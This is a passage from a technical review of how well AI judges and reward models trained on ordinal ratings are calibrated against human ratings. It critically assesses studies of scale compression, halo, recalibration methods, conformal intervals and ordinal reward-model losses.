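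GPT-5 came within one step of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about as often as an image model trained on drawings from the same study (91%). But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people scored 5. Overall, 34.0% of its scores erred towards the middle of the scale, compared with 25.6% for the image model. The same pattern appeared in a set of Thai drawings. Adding thirty scored examples to the prompt raised the share of 5s that GPT-5 got right from 22% to 52%, but raised the share of 0s it got right only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious, lowered the share of 5s it got right to 5%.

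Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to avoid extreme scores. This fits the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 drawings that people scored 0 and to only two that people scored 1. It does not fit the top very well, because GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people scored 4 and to only 22 that people scored 5. A judge that merely avoided 5s would still give more of them to the better drawings. The more likely problem is that GPT-5 did not separate 4s from 5s the way people did, which stretching its scores would not fix.

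The usual plot for compression groups responses by human rating and shows the judge's average score for each group, which makes any calibrated but uncertain judge look compressed. If a judge's scores are its best estimates of the human rating and explain a quarter of the variance, its average score rises by only 0.25 steps for each step in the human rating, even though the judge is calibrated. The test for calibration groups responses by the judge's score instead. If the average human rating then rises by more than one step for each step in the judge's score, the judge is compressing the scale.

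Errors in the human ratings exaggerate compression too, because a very high mark is probably partly luck. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. To remove the effect of luck, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's mark and compared the judges with the other rater. All eleven judges still showed compression on two of the four essay sets, but it was absent on the third and reversed on the fourth. This is decent evidence that compression depends on the material and is not a general trait of AI judges.

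How much compression matters depends on the action level. Zhang and colleagues count scores of 3 or less as a sign of impairment, so changing a 0 to a 1, or a 5 to a 4, doesn't affect any screening decision. The bigger problem at that boundary was that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4 or 5 to only 28% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5. Checking each boundary would reveal both faults. Within-one accuracy would not show the compression, and neither would the average signed difference, in which errors at the two ends cancel.

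### Halo

Halo matters for data such as HelpSteer2, where each response is rated on several qualities. Sunkavalli measured it by fitting a many-facet Rasch model and correlating the residuals across qualities. In the planned comparison, the correlation averaged 0.26 for judges and 0.15 for trained raters, but the two groups had marked different essays under different schemes. When eleven judges marked the same qualities of the same essays as the raters, the result reversed. The judges' medians were 0.19 and 0.37 on the two essay sets, while the raters' figures ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. So there is no good evidence that judges show more halo than people.

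The human figures had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only human raters, so halo figures from different studies are hard to compare. Scoring each quality separately with ECE or the RPS would miss halo completely, because the forecasts for each quality can be calibrated even when their errors are correlated across qualities.

### Instability and overconfidence

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest shift was 19 points, still more than chance would explain. Kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted it would stay the same. Kappa does not show the direction of a shift, but comparing both versions' marks on the same essays does. Twenty essays are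 enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and the 19-point shift needs about 100. An audit that tests only one version, once, will miss these shifts whatever metric it uses.

Prompts can change the scale as well. One fine-tuned judge in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* scored responses either singly or in groups of about five, with examples in the prompt. The grouped format raised its rank correlation with the workers from 0.214 to 0.263 but lowered the correlation between average scores for whole tasks from 0.215 to 0.096. The grouped scores mostly reflected a response's rank within its group, so a 7 on one task was no longer comparable with a 7 on another. Both changes reappeared in a separate set of ratings, under criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

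None of these audits collected probabilities, so they provide only indirect evidence of overconfidence. In the essay audit, repeated marks from the same judge for the same essay had an average standard deviation of about 43 points. The typical error against the human mark (the root mean squared error) was 165 points for the best judges and 243 for the worst, even after averaging three runs. A forecast built from repeated runs would therefore be roughly four times too narrow, or worse. Much of the variation between runs also came from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, and had little to do with how hard the essay was to mark. ECE and the reliability term of the RPS would detect this overconfidence, but agreement measures such as kappa would not, and a judge's consistency with itself could easily be mistaken for accuracy.

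### The length of the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six AI judges rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one side's ratings are consistently higher than the other's.

| Scale | Among people | Among judges | Between people and judges |
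|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but this is weak evidence for a general rule. The 0–100 scale came close and did better on sentence similarity, while the 0–10 scale did best on open-ended chat questions. Each of the six benchmarks contributed only 25 items. Raters could also use fractions, so the 0–5 scale was no coarser than the others, and the result does not show how many steps a whole-number scale should have.

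The drop on the 0–10 scale may even be due to the human raters. The AI judges agreed with each other best on that scale, whereas agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836. Pooling the items hides other differences. For summaries rated on the 0–5 scale, agreement was only 0.573 among the AI judges but 0.930 among the human raters.

### Items with several defensible ratings

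A rater may find more than one rating reasonable, for instance because the instructions are vague or context is missing. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Indeterminacy differs from disagreement between raters, but the two look the same in most rating tasks because each rater must choose a single label.

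Suppose 60% of raters give a response a 3 for harm and 40% give it a 4. This could mean that 60% would accept only a 3 and the rest only a 4, or that every rater finds both ratings reasonable and 60% happen to pick the 3. The ideal forecast of the labels is the same in both cases, but an operator who wants to block anything that a reader could reasonably rate 4 has a much stronger reason to block the response in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot infer from single choices which ratings people would accept unless the task has an option for every combination, such as "maybe" when both yes and no are reasonable. If people choose the lower rating when both are reasonable and a judge chooses the higher one, an audit will find an offset that looks like a difference in severity, even though the people and the judge would accept the same ratings.

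Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge chosen for its agreement with forced labels could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen using all the acceptable ratings. The most striking change in ranking was for rating the toxicity of online comments, where Mistral Small went from second worst to best.

However, that data set contained only forced labels, and one of them combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". An earlier version of the analysis, with five judges, shows how much the results depend on this assumption. If the share is 0%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agrees with the human ratings on whether to allow or suppress a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small 6%. If the share is 40%, the figures are 42% and 100%. The example shows that forced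 labels can't be used to determine which judge is better, but it doesn't establish that Mistral Small is.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend defining tasks fully where possible, or else asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable. The second option is more practical on a five-step scale, since raters can mark only 31 possible combinations of ratings. The evaluation then compares, for each rating, the share of human and judge answers that include it. These shares can add up to more than 1, so the RPS can't be applied directly, but each rating can have its own Brier score. In their simulations, using three raters per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested.

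### From audit to training

When each response has only one human rating, as in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, we cannot tell from a disagreement whether the person or the judge made the mistake. Operators also cannot safely apply an offset measured on one task to another. When Sunkavalli asked judges for one overall mark instead of five separate ones on the same essays, their severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks.

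Above all, none of the five studies trained a model on the judges' scores, so they cannot show whether correcting a judge's faults would improve the trained model. An offset that is the same for every response cancels out when training compares different responses to the same prompt, so removing Sonnet 4.6's 189-point offset might change nothing. Confusion between the top two ratings barely affects an average, but it could matter a lot if training keeps only the best responses. To find out, researchers would have to train one policy on the original scores and another on the corrected ones, then have people compare the responses without knowing which policy wrote them.

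## Trials of recalibrating AI judges against human ratings

An AI judge that scores two points too low may not need retraining. Researchers can leave the model unchanged, collect human ratings for some of the responses it has scored, learn a correction from them and test it on other responses. Trials of such corrections report large improvements, but they use different measures. Some score the forecast for each response, some compare the overall distributions of judge and human ratings, and some count how many human ratings fall inside an interval. A correction can do very well on one measure and achieve little on another.

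### Correcting forecasts with a few labels

*CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) tested how far a few labels can improve a judge's probabilities. Four small open-weight models read product reviews and predicted the reviewer's own rating, from one to five stars. They also read transcripts of video segments and rated the sentiment on seven levels, with an average sentiment score as the correct answer. Neither task involved helpfulness or harm, and predicting a reviewer's star rating is probably easier than predicting how a stranger will rate an AI's answer.

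The models were far too confident. Their highest probability averaged 0.92 to 0.96, but the top rating of the main model, with 7 billion parameters, was right for only 66% to 75% of reviews and 32% of video segments. It also tended to give reviews too few stars. A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to mix its forecast with the base rates:

corrected forecast = β × judge's forecast + (1 − β) × base rates

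The reliability weight β cannot correct a judge that always rates one step too low. Suppose the judge assigns all its probability to 3, the correct rating is 4, and 25% of all ratings are 4s. With β = 0.6, rating 4 gets a probability of only 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Lowering β to 0 raises this to the maximum of 0.25, but then the judge has no influence. The maximum is the same even if every response that the judge rates 3 should get a 4.

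CORDIAL has five parameters, which act in four steps:

1. A temperature flattens or sharpens the judge's forecast.
2. A gain s and an offset d move each rating y to a new position, c = s × y + d. An offset corrects severity, and a gain above 1 stretches a compressed scale.
3. A concentration κ spreads the probability around the new position. Rating z gets a weight of exp(−κ(z − c)²), and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.
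4. A strength ρ mixes the result with the base rates.

If the judge is certain of a 3, an offset of 1 with s = 1 and κ = 1 gives ratings 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.00, 0.01, 0.21, 0.57 and 0.21. After mixing with ρ = 0.9, rating 4 still has a probability of 0.54.

Many settings of the parameters fit 20 labels about equally well, so the method averages the forecasts from 300 plausible settings. This improved the log score by up to 0.134 with ten labels or fewer and made no difference with 100 or more. The final forecast also blends in three ordinary calibrators: temperature scaling, a version that adjusts each rating separately, and a cumulative-link regression. With 20 labels, the main model had these log scores:

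| Forecast | Music reviews | Beauty reviews | Software reviews | Video sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted judge | 1.339 | 2.052 | 2.093 | 5.806 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.693 | 0.766 | 0.792 | 1.682 |
| Three ordinary calibrators | 0.519 | 0.654 | 0.742 | 1.383 |
| CORDIAL | 0.473 | 0.596 | 0.718 | 1.330 |

Ordinary calibrators account for most of the drop from 1.339 to 0.473 on music reviews. Temperature scaling alone achieves three quarters of it, and the new correction adds only 0.046 to what the ordinary calibrators achieve together. The drop is also large partly because the unadjusted judge is a very weak benchmark. A forecast that gives all ratings the same probability scores ln 5 = 1.61 on five ratings and ln 7 = 1.95 on seven, and the unadjusted judge did worse than that on three of the four data sets. It often gave almost no probability to the correct rating, and its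 score would have been worse if the researchers had not raised every probability below 0.0001 to that value.

The RPS supports the smaller claim. With 20 labels, it was 0.008 to 0.017 better for CORDIAL than for the three ordinary calibrators, so the correction improved the probabilities, but it did not improve accuracy. Putting the labels in the judge's prompt as examples gave accuracy similar to CORDIAL's but worse probabilities, with a log score 2.3 to 3.3 times as high.

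More flexible methods outperform CORDIAL once there are enough labels. Each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log score, where n is the number of labels. On a five-step scale, Dirichlet calibration needs 30 parameters, compared with 5 for CORDIAL, because it lets the probability of every rating affect every other. With unlimited labels it would beat CORDIAL on music reviews by about 0.018, so it should overtake at around (30 − 5) / (2 × 0.018) ≈ 700 labels. Its first clear lead came at 1,000 labels on music reviews and at 500 to 2,000 on the other data sets. With only 20 labels, Dirichlet calibration reversed part of the scale in 45% to 70% of fits, so that a higher rating from the judge led to a lower forecast, compared with at most 10% of fits for CORDIAL.

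The Bridge model of Maia Polo and colleagues takes a similar approach but was tested on ratings of AI responses. It first finds the hidden score and cut-points that best reproduce the judge's forecast. It then fits a second cumulative-link model that predicts human ratings from that hidden score. On a five-step scale, the second model needs only a slope and four cut-points for the human ratings.

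The researchers fitted Bridge to between 20 and 320 human labels for each of six judges on two data sets. BigGen Bench has ratings from 1 to 5, and Chatbot Arena has wins, ties and losses between pairs of responses. Bridge beat the unadjusted forecasts on log score, per-rating ECE and accuracy. It never did worse than an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, and it did clearly better on BigGen Bench. But a variant that ignored the order of the ratings also performed well, so the trial is weak evidence that using the order explains Bridge's results. The ECE results deserve the least weight, because BigGen Bench had only about 55 test responses per bin and chance accounts for part of every method's error.

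### Matching the overall distribution

Quantile matching aims to make the judge's ratings as a whole look like the human ratings. Subasic and colleagues replace a judge's score j with

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores that are at most j, and F_H⁻¹ returns the lowest human rating with at least that share of human ratings at or below it. If 30% of the judge's scores are at most 2 and 30% of human ratings are at most 3, every judge score of 2 becomes a 3. The streaming version updates both distributions whenever a new human rating arrives.

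The map doesn't depend on which human rating belongs to which response, so shuffling the ratings among the responses would produce the same correction.

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods on five data sets with five-step scales, including HelpSteer2, using GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models as judges. They held back 30% of the data for testing. Streaming quantile matching had a median absolute error of 0.53 rating steps, 31% lower than that of the unadjusted scores. Its median Wasserstein distance was 28% lower, at 0.26. This distance is the average number of steps ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a five-step scale, it is the sum of |F_J(k) − F_H(k)| over the four boundaries between steps.

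Pooled over methods, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Quantile matching can make two scores equal but never reverse their order, so it cannot make a judge better at identifying the best response. That ability matters most when training compares responses.

A perfect population match is possible even if the judge knows nothing. Suppose people give half of the responses a 1 and half a 5, and a judge gives half a 2 and half a 4, with no relation between the two. Quantile matching turns every 2 into a 1 and every 4 into a 5. The table compares this with giving every response a 3:

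| Scores | Wasserstein distance | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2s and 4s | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| Mapped to 1s and 5s | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 50% |
| Always 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

The mapping removes all the distance between the populations, but the absolute error stays at 2.0 because half of the mapped scores are exactly right and the other half are off by four steps. The squared error increases. Exact match rises from 0% to 50%, so even better agreement on single responses does not prove that a judge's scores are informative. A forecast that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each end of the scale would have an RPS of 0.25, half that of the mapped scores.

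The real judges' scores contained useful information, as their rank correlation shows, but the measures conflicted in the same way. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from judge scores to human ratings, lowered the median absolute error by 26% but increased the Wasserstein distance by 9%. Like the refitted scores in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, its predictions are averages and vary too little. Quantile matching keeps the spread, so it is the right method for estimating how many responses people would rate 5, but it can increase the error on single responses.

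The error of 0.53 is probably a little optimistic. The researchers compared the unadjusted judge with each method's best checkpoint, the point in the stream of labels where the correction did best on the test data, which an operator cannot identify in advance. Stopping after 200 labels typically gave results 5% to 6% worse, which would put the error at about 0.56, close to isotonic regression's 0.57. None of the 17 methods gave every item the same rating as a baseline, so it is unclear how much the judge contributes to the low error.

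The data set mattered more than the method. On BigGen Bench, where each item has its own scoring instructions, no method came within 5% of the methods' average error when fitted to all the labels at once. A score of 3 can mean something different for each item, and a single map cannot correct for that. Averaged over the methods, correction also reduced the difference in error between GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20b by 84%, to 0.023 steps. That makes the smaller model attractive for estimating average quality, but the two models may still differ in how well they rank responses.

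### Corrections that use more than the score

A correction can improve the ranking if it uses information that the judge's score leaves out. Bridge can include features of the response, such as its length. When Maia Polo and colleagues added them, they found that all six judges scored longer responses lower than shorter ones that people liked equally well. For GPT-4.1 on BigGen Bench, each standard deviation of added length lowered the judge's hidden score by 0.39. Bridge adds the difference back, so a long response can then rank above a short one. Including features improved the log score on both data sets, although most of the improvement came from the basic correction.

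LLM-Rubric, the method of Hashemi and colleagues, asks the judge more questions. The judge, the now outdated GPT-3.5, answered nine questions about conversations with an IT help assistant, covering matters such as citations, conciseness and overall satisfaction. A small neural network used all nine forecasts to predict the satisfaction rating, from 1 to 4, that a particular person would give. The researchers trained it on 741 ratings of synthetic conversations and tested it on 223 real ones:

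| Prediction | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Judge's own expected rating | 0.901 |
| Constant average | 0.82 |
| Network with the satisfaction question only | 0.784 |
| Network without rater-specific weights | 0.601 |
| Full network | 0.422 |

The judge's own rating predicted human ratings less well than a constant did, and correcting it without the extra questions barely helped. Nearly all of the improvement came from those questions and from knowing who the rater was. An operator predicting an unknown user's reaction has only the extra questions to work with.

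The size of the improvement is doubtful, however. On the synthetic conversations, the full network's error was 0.396, again compared with 0.82 for a constant prediction. That would mean the network explained about three quarters of the variance in the ratings, which requires a correlation of at least 0.87. The reported correlation is 0.40. Both figures can be right only if they were calculated differently, for example if the correlation is an average over individual raters. More direct evidence of calibration comes from a smoothed version of ECE, which was below 0.05 for each of the four ratings on the synthetic conversations.

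Human-Residual Steering, developed by Lyu and colleagues, changes the judge's internal calculations. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next. The method adds a small correction to the hidden state at one layer, and the remaining layers produce a new forecast. A linear function computes the correction from the original hidden state and rating scores. Training minimises the RPS against every individual human rating, so the target is the raters' vote shares.

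The main test used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge on 14 benchmarks, 11 of them with ordered ratings. For each item, Lyu and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the forecast and the human vote shares. This distance is 0 if the two are identical and 0.83 if they do not overlap. Steering reduced the average from 0.565 to 0.352. Dirichlet calibration, which uses only the judge's output, reduced it to 0.377, so most of the improvement did not require access to the hidden state. For helpfulness on HelpSteer2, the distance was 0.542 for the unadjusted judge, 0.448 with Dirichlet calibration and 0.432 with steering.

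The hidden state was more useful for ranking, raising the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.449 to 0.579. The best competing method in that comparison reached 0.474. The comparison was not quite equal, though, because steering used the full training sets (14,190 responses for HelpSteer2) and the other methods used at most 1,500 responses.

The Jensen–Shannon distance is a poor main measure because it ignores the order of the ratings and can reward false certainty when there are few raters. Suppose each of three raters gives a response a 4 with probability 0.8 and a 3 with probability 0.2. A forecast of exactly those probabilities has an expected distance of 0.219 from the raters' vote shares, but a forecast that is certain of a 4 has an expected distance of only 0.200. The certain forecast scores better because all three raters choose the 4 more than half the time, and it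 then matches their votes perfectly.

Proper scores on individual ratings do not have this problem, and they mostly confirm the result. Steering beat every output-based calibrator on 12 of the 14 benchmarks, although only 8 of those differences were statistically significant. However, in single-run comparisons, a classifier trained on the judge's scores for several qualities had a lower ECE than steering in 8 of 11 cases. Fine-tuning the judge also achieved a slightly lower average distance (0.338) than steering.

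Better forecasts for individual items can also make population estimates more precise. Lyu and colleagues estimated population statistics by combining the judge's forecasts with human ratings for 10% of the items. On HelpSteer2 and a set of coding preferences, adding the steered judge's forecasts improved precision as much as collecting 38% to 39% more human ratings. The unadjusted judge's forecasts helped little or made the estimates worse. This method is safer than relying on a matched distribution alone because the human ratings correct the judge's remaining bias.

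### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a range of ratings instead of a probability for each one. In the simplest version, people rate a calibration set of responses, and the analyst records how far the judge's score was from each human rating. With 99 responses and a target coverage of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.2, a new response with a score of 3.4 gets the interval 2.2 to 4.6, which on a whole-number scale means a 3 or a 4.

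Coverage is the share of human ratings that fall inside their intervals. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 90% on average. This holds however bad the judge is, as long as the new responses are exchangeable with the calibration set, which roughly means that they come from the same source. A bad judge gets wide intervals, so the width shows whether the judge is useful.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods with three judges on summaries and reasoning problems. They also moved the ends of each interval to the nearest possible ratings, which raised coverage. The method that they found best overall produced these intervals for GPT-4o mini, on a scale from 1 to 5:

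| Task | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, consistency | 0.68 | 92% |
| Summaries, fluency | 0.91 | 91% |
| Summaries, relevance | 1.97 | 93% |
| Summaries, coherence | 2.62 | 93% |
| Mathematics problems | 2.09 | 87% |
| Common-sense reasoning | 2.93 | 89% |

The scale is 4 points wide, so an interval of 2.93 points excludes very little. Another method's intervals averaged 3.82 points and covered 97% of the ratings on a reading task.

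The narrow intervals for consistency and fluency do not necessarily show that the judge is accurate. About 85% of the expert ratings for these two qualities are 5s, as Lyu and colleagues report for the same summaries, so a fixed interval near the top of the scale would cover most of them without any judge. For the same reason, the large improvements from using the interval's midpoint as a corrected score should be compared with those from always predicting 5. On fluency, the midpoint reduced GPT-4o mini's mean absolute error from 1.98 to 0.49. Always predicting 5 would have an error of at most about 0.6, since it would be wrong for only about 15% of ratings, by up to four points each.

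Coverage was also too low in some cases. Before adjustment, one method's intervals covered only 69% of the ratings on the reading task. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning data sets, with about 200 items each, were too small for good calibration. But the coverage guarantee holds even for small calibration sets, so a shortfall this large over 30 random splits suggests that the method, as applied, did not meet the theorem's conditions. Operators should check coverage on fresh ratings before relying on it.

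Even when average coverage is exactly right, the intervals may be unreliable for particular kinds of responses. Suppose 80 of 100 responses answer factual questions and 20 are poems. If the intervals cover every rating of the factual answers but only half the ratings of the poems, total coverage is still 90%. Haas and colleagues distinguish this average guarantee, called marginal coverage, from conditional coverage, which must hold for every kind of input. No method can generally guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data.

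Calibration of the forecast requires more than an interval. An interval from 2 to 4 does not show whether a rating of 4 has a probability of 0.05 or 0.80, and an operator who blocks responses rated 4 or more for harm needs to know that probability.

Haas and colleagues use the RPS to build sets of ratings that respect the order of the scale. They compute the RPS of every forecast in the calibration set and choose a threshold that is at or above about 90% of the scores. The set for a new response contains every rating that would give its forecast an RPS no higher than the threshold. If the forecast gives ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05, the corresponding scores are 0.42, 0.19, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.34. A threshold of 0.15 gives the set {3, 4}, and a threshold of 0.20 adds 2.

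These sets never have gaps, because the RPS falls as the assumed human rating moves up to the median of the forecast and rises after that. Moving the assumed rating from k to k+1 changes the RPS by (2Fₖ − 1)/(K−1), which is negative below the median and positive above it. In tests on images and tabular data, the sets balanced narrowness and small misses well, but the researchers did not test them on AI judges.

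Whether a set of ratings should have gaps is debatable. Haas and colleagues describe doctors who split between a very pessimistic and a very optimistic prognosis, and argue that leaving out the outcomes in between would understate the uncertainty. But if a forecast puts 0.5 on rating 1 and 0.5 on rating 5, all five ratings have an RPS of 0.25, so the set contains either the whole scale or nothing. A judge with no information might also produce the whole scale. The original forecast is more useful to an operator who acts at a known threshold, such as a rating of 4, because it puts the chance of a rating of 4 or more at 50%.

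## Experiments with reward models trained on ordinal feedback

Developers who train their own reward model can use the order of the ratings during training, rather than waiting to correct the model's forecasts afterwards. Several recent papers report that this improves calibration. However, most of them define calibration in terms of pairs of responses, such as how often the model picks the better one at a given confidence, rather than the probabilities of single ratings.

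### Older ways of using graded preferences

Developers train a Bradley–Terry model by minimising the average of −ln σ(Δ) over the observed choices, where Δ is the preferred response's reward minus the other's and σ(Δ) is the model's probability for that choice. This loss is the log score for a yes-or-no question, so it is strictly proper for each pair of responses. If 80% of people prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest when its reward is 1.39 higher than the second's, since σ(1.39) = 0.80.

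The loss treats "slightly better" and "significantly better" alike. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three earlier ways of adding the grade:

- Margins, from Meta's work on Llama 2: −ln σ(Δ − m), where m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".
- Loss scaling, from the HelpSteer2 project: −m ln σ(Δ), where m is 3, 2 or 1.
- Soft labels: −p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−Δ), where p is 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65.

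Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these numbers by hand, without any model of how people assign grades. The three methods also change the meaning of σ(Δ). Suppose again that 80% of people prefer the first response and 20% the second:

| Method | Grades | σ(Δ) at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | any | 0.80 |
| Margin | all "slightly better" | 0.90 |
| Margin | all "significantly better" | 0.98 |
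| Loss scaling | all the same | 0.80 |
| Loss scaling | the 80% say "slightly", the 20% "significantly" | 0.57 |
| Soft labels | all "slightly better" | 0.65 |

Adding margins to the loss makes the model overconfident, and soft labels make it underconfident. Scaling the loss by preference strength makes the predicted probability reflect how strongly raters prefer a response as well as how many prefer it. Any of these methods may be fine for ranking, but their probabilities need recalibrating before anyone interprets them as frequencies.

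### Ordered logit on reward differences

Afsharrad and colleagues instead treat the grade as a rating on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They use a cumulative-link model with the logit link and the reward difference as the hidden score, and train the network and the cut-points together by likelihood. In the symmetric version, the cut-points are symmetric around 0, so swapping the two responses reverses the forecast probabilities across the scale. Estimating the cut-points on each side of 0 separately gave worse rankings in 10 of 12 comparisons.

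The 12 comparisons cover every combination of three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two training sets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and two benchmarks that test whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The symmetric model averaged 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for loss scaling, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. At least one of the older methods outperformed the symmetric model in 5 of the 12 comparisons, and each result comes from a single training run, so the gain in ranking accuracy looks real but small.

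The bigger difference was in predicting the grade itself. The older methods do not produce grades, so the researchers froze those models and fitted cut-points to their reward differences afterwards. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the results were:

| Method | Mean absolute error | Exact | Within one level | Within two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss scaling, cut-points added | 2.667 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
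| Margins, cut-points added | 2.181 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft labels, cut-points added | 1.725 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Ordered logit, trained together | 1.060 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |

The lead is far larger than chance would produce with 448 pairs, but the other three models perform very poorly. Across the HelpSteer2 preference data, 22% of pairs have the label 0. If the test pairs are typical, answering 0 every time would be exactly right more often than any of the three. Its mean absolute error would be at most 0.78 × 3 = 2.34, which is lower than that of loss scaling.

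Much of this is probably because the researchers fitted the cut-points on the same 8,677 pairs they had used to train the reward models. A large network partly memorises its training pairs, so its reward differences are cleaner on those pairs than on new ones, and cut-points fitted to the training pairs will not suit new pairs. With margins, accuracy within one level was 77.8% on the training pairs and 48.7% on the test pairs. The ordered logit overfitted too, with exact matches falling from 60.2% to 29.7%. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that fitting cut-points afterwards cannot recover the information learned through joint training. A fair test of that claim would require fitting the cut-points on new pairs, as CORDIAL and the Bridge model do with human labels.

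The paper also gives higher figures, about 55% exact and 85% within one level. These come from HelpSteer3 validation pairs, which the researchers also used to choose which version of the model to keep, so they are not a second estimate of the 29.7% and 72.5%.

None of these figures reflects the model's confidence, and they all count some very different errors equally. For a pair that people graded +1, predictions of −1 and +3 are both two levels off, but the first reverses the preference while the second only exaggerates it.

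### Smaller errors in reward units

The paper argues that the ordered logit is better calibrated because its errors are smaller. On the RewardBench benchmark, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model misranked 433 pairs and the ordered logit misranked 282. In the pairs each model misranked, the Bradley–Terry model scored the worse response higher by an average of 3.827 points, and the ordered logit by 0.501 points, which is 87% less.

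These points are raw reward units, and the two training methods put rewards on different scales. Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large cut-points, which also limits the reward differences, as their training curves show. A Bradley–Terry model has no cut-points to penalise. Dividing all its rewards by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings. Its largest errors would fall from about 20 to about 2.6, compared with about 2.5 for the ordered logit. After rescaling, the ordered logit makes fewer errors, but not noticeably smaller ones.

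Dividing rewards by a constant is temperature scaling, and it might well improve the Bradley–Terry model's calibration, since a difference of 3.827 means 98% confidence in the wrong response. But testing this requires the correctly ranked pairs as well as the wrong ones. A model that gave every response almost the same reward would have tiny errors and a confidence close to 50% on every pair, so it would be badly calibrated if it ranked 85% of pairs correctly.

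An experiment with corrupted labels shows that ranking accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts the grades. The researchers moved between a quarter and all of the training labels up or down one level at random, staying within the scale. The RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. But when every label was corrupted, a pair that people graded +3 was labeled +3 half the time and +2 otherwise. A model that learned these labels perfectly would give +3 a probability of 0.5 when the correct probability is 1.

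### Rating probabilities learned from preferences

The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. It reads them off the next-token probabilities of the nine digits. But its main training data are 130,000 or so preferences with no ratings attached. The loss is minus the logarithm of

P(preferred response rates higher) = Σᵢ p(i) × P(other response rates below i)

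where p(i) is the probability that the preferred response gets rating i. The formula treats the two ratings as independent draws.

This loss pushes probability towards the ends of the scale. Moving a small amount ε of the preferred response's probability from rating k to k+1 never lowers the result, and raises it by ε times the other response's probability of k. Moving the other response's probability down the scale likewise never lowers the result, so a single labelled pair pulls the preferred response's forecast towards 9 and the other's towards 1.

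Conflicting preferences limit that pull, but they still do not make the true rating probabilities optimal. Suppose people rate the first response 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the second 5, 6 or 7 with the same probabilities. If the ratings are independent and people toss a coin when they tie, 81% of choices favour the first response. The average loss for various forecasts is:

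| Forecast for the first response | Forecast for the second response | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | True probabilities | 0.82 |
| 9 with 0.81, 1 with 0.19 | 5 for certain | 0.48 |
| 5 for certain | 1 with 0.81, 9 with 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 7 for certain | 6 with 0.81, 8 with 0.19 | 0.48 |

The true probabilities have the highest loss because they assign a probability of one quarter to a tie, and the loss does not reward probability placed on ties. The other three forecasts all have the lowest possible loss, although they differ in almost every respect, including which response raters disagree about. The paper treats the width of OPRM's distribution as a measure of uncertainty, but preferences alone cannot show whether that width is correct.

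Perfect rating probabilities don't guarantee correct preference probabilities either. Suppose half the raters are strict and give two responses a 4 and a 3, while the other half are lenient and give them a 5 and a 4. Everyone prefers the first response. But even with the correct rating probabilities for each response, the formula gives only a 0.75 chance that the first is rated higher, because it treats the two ratings as independent when the same person gives both.

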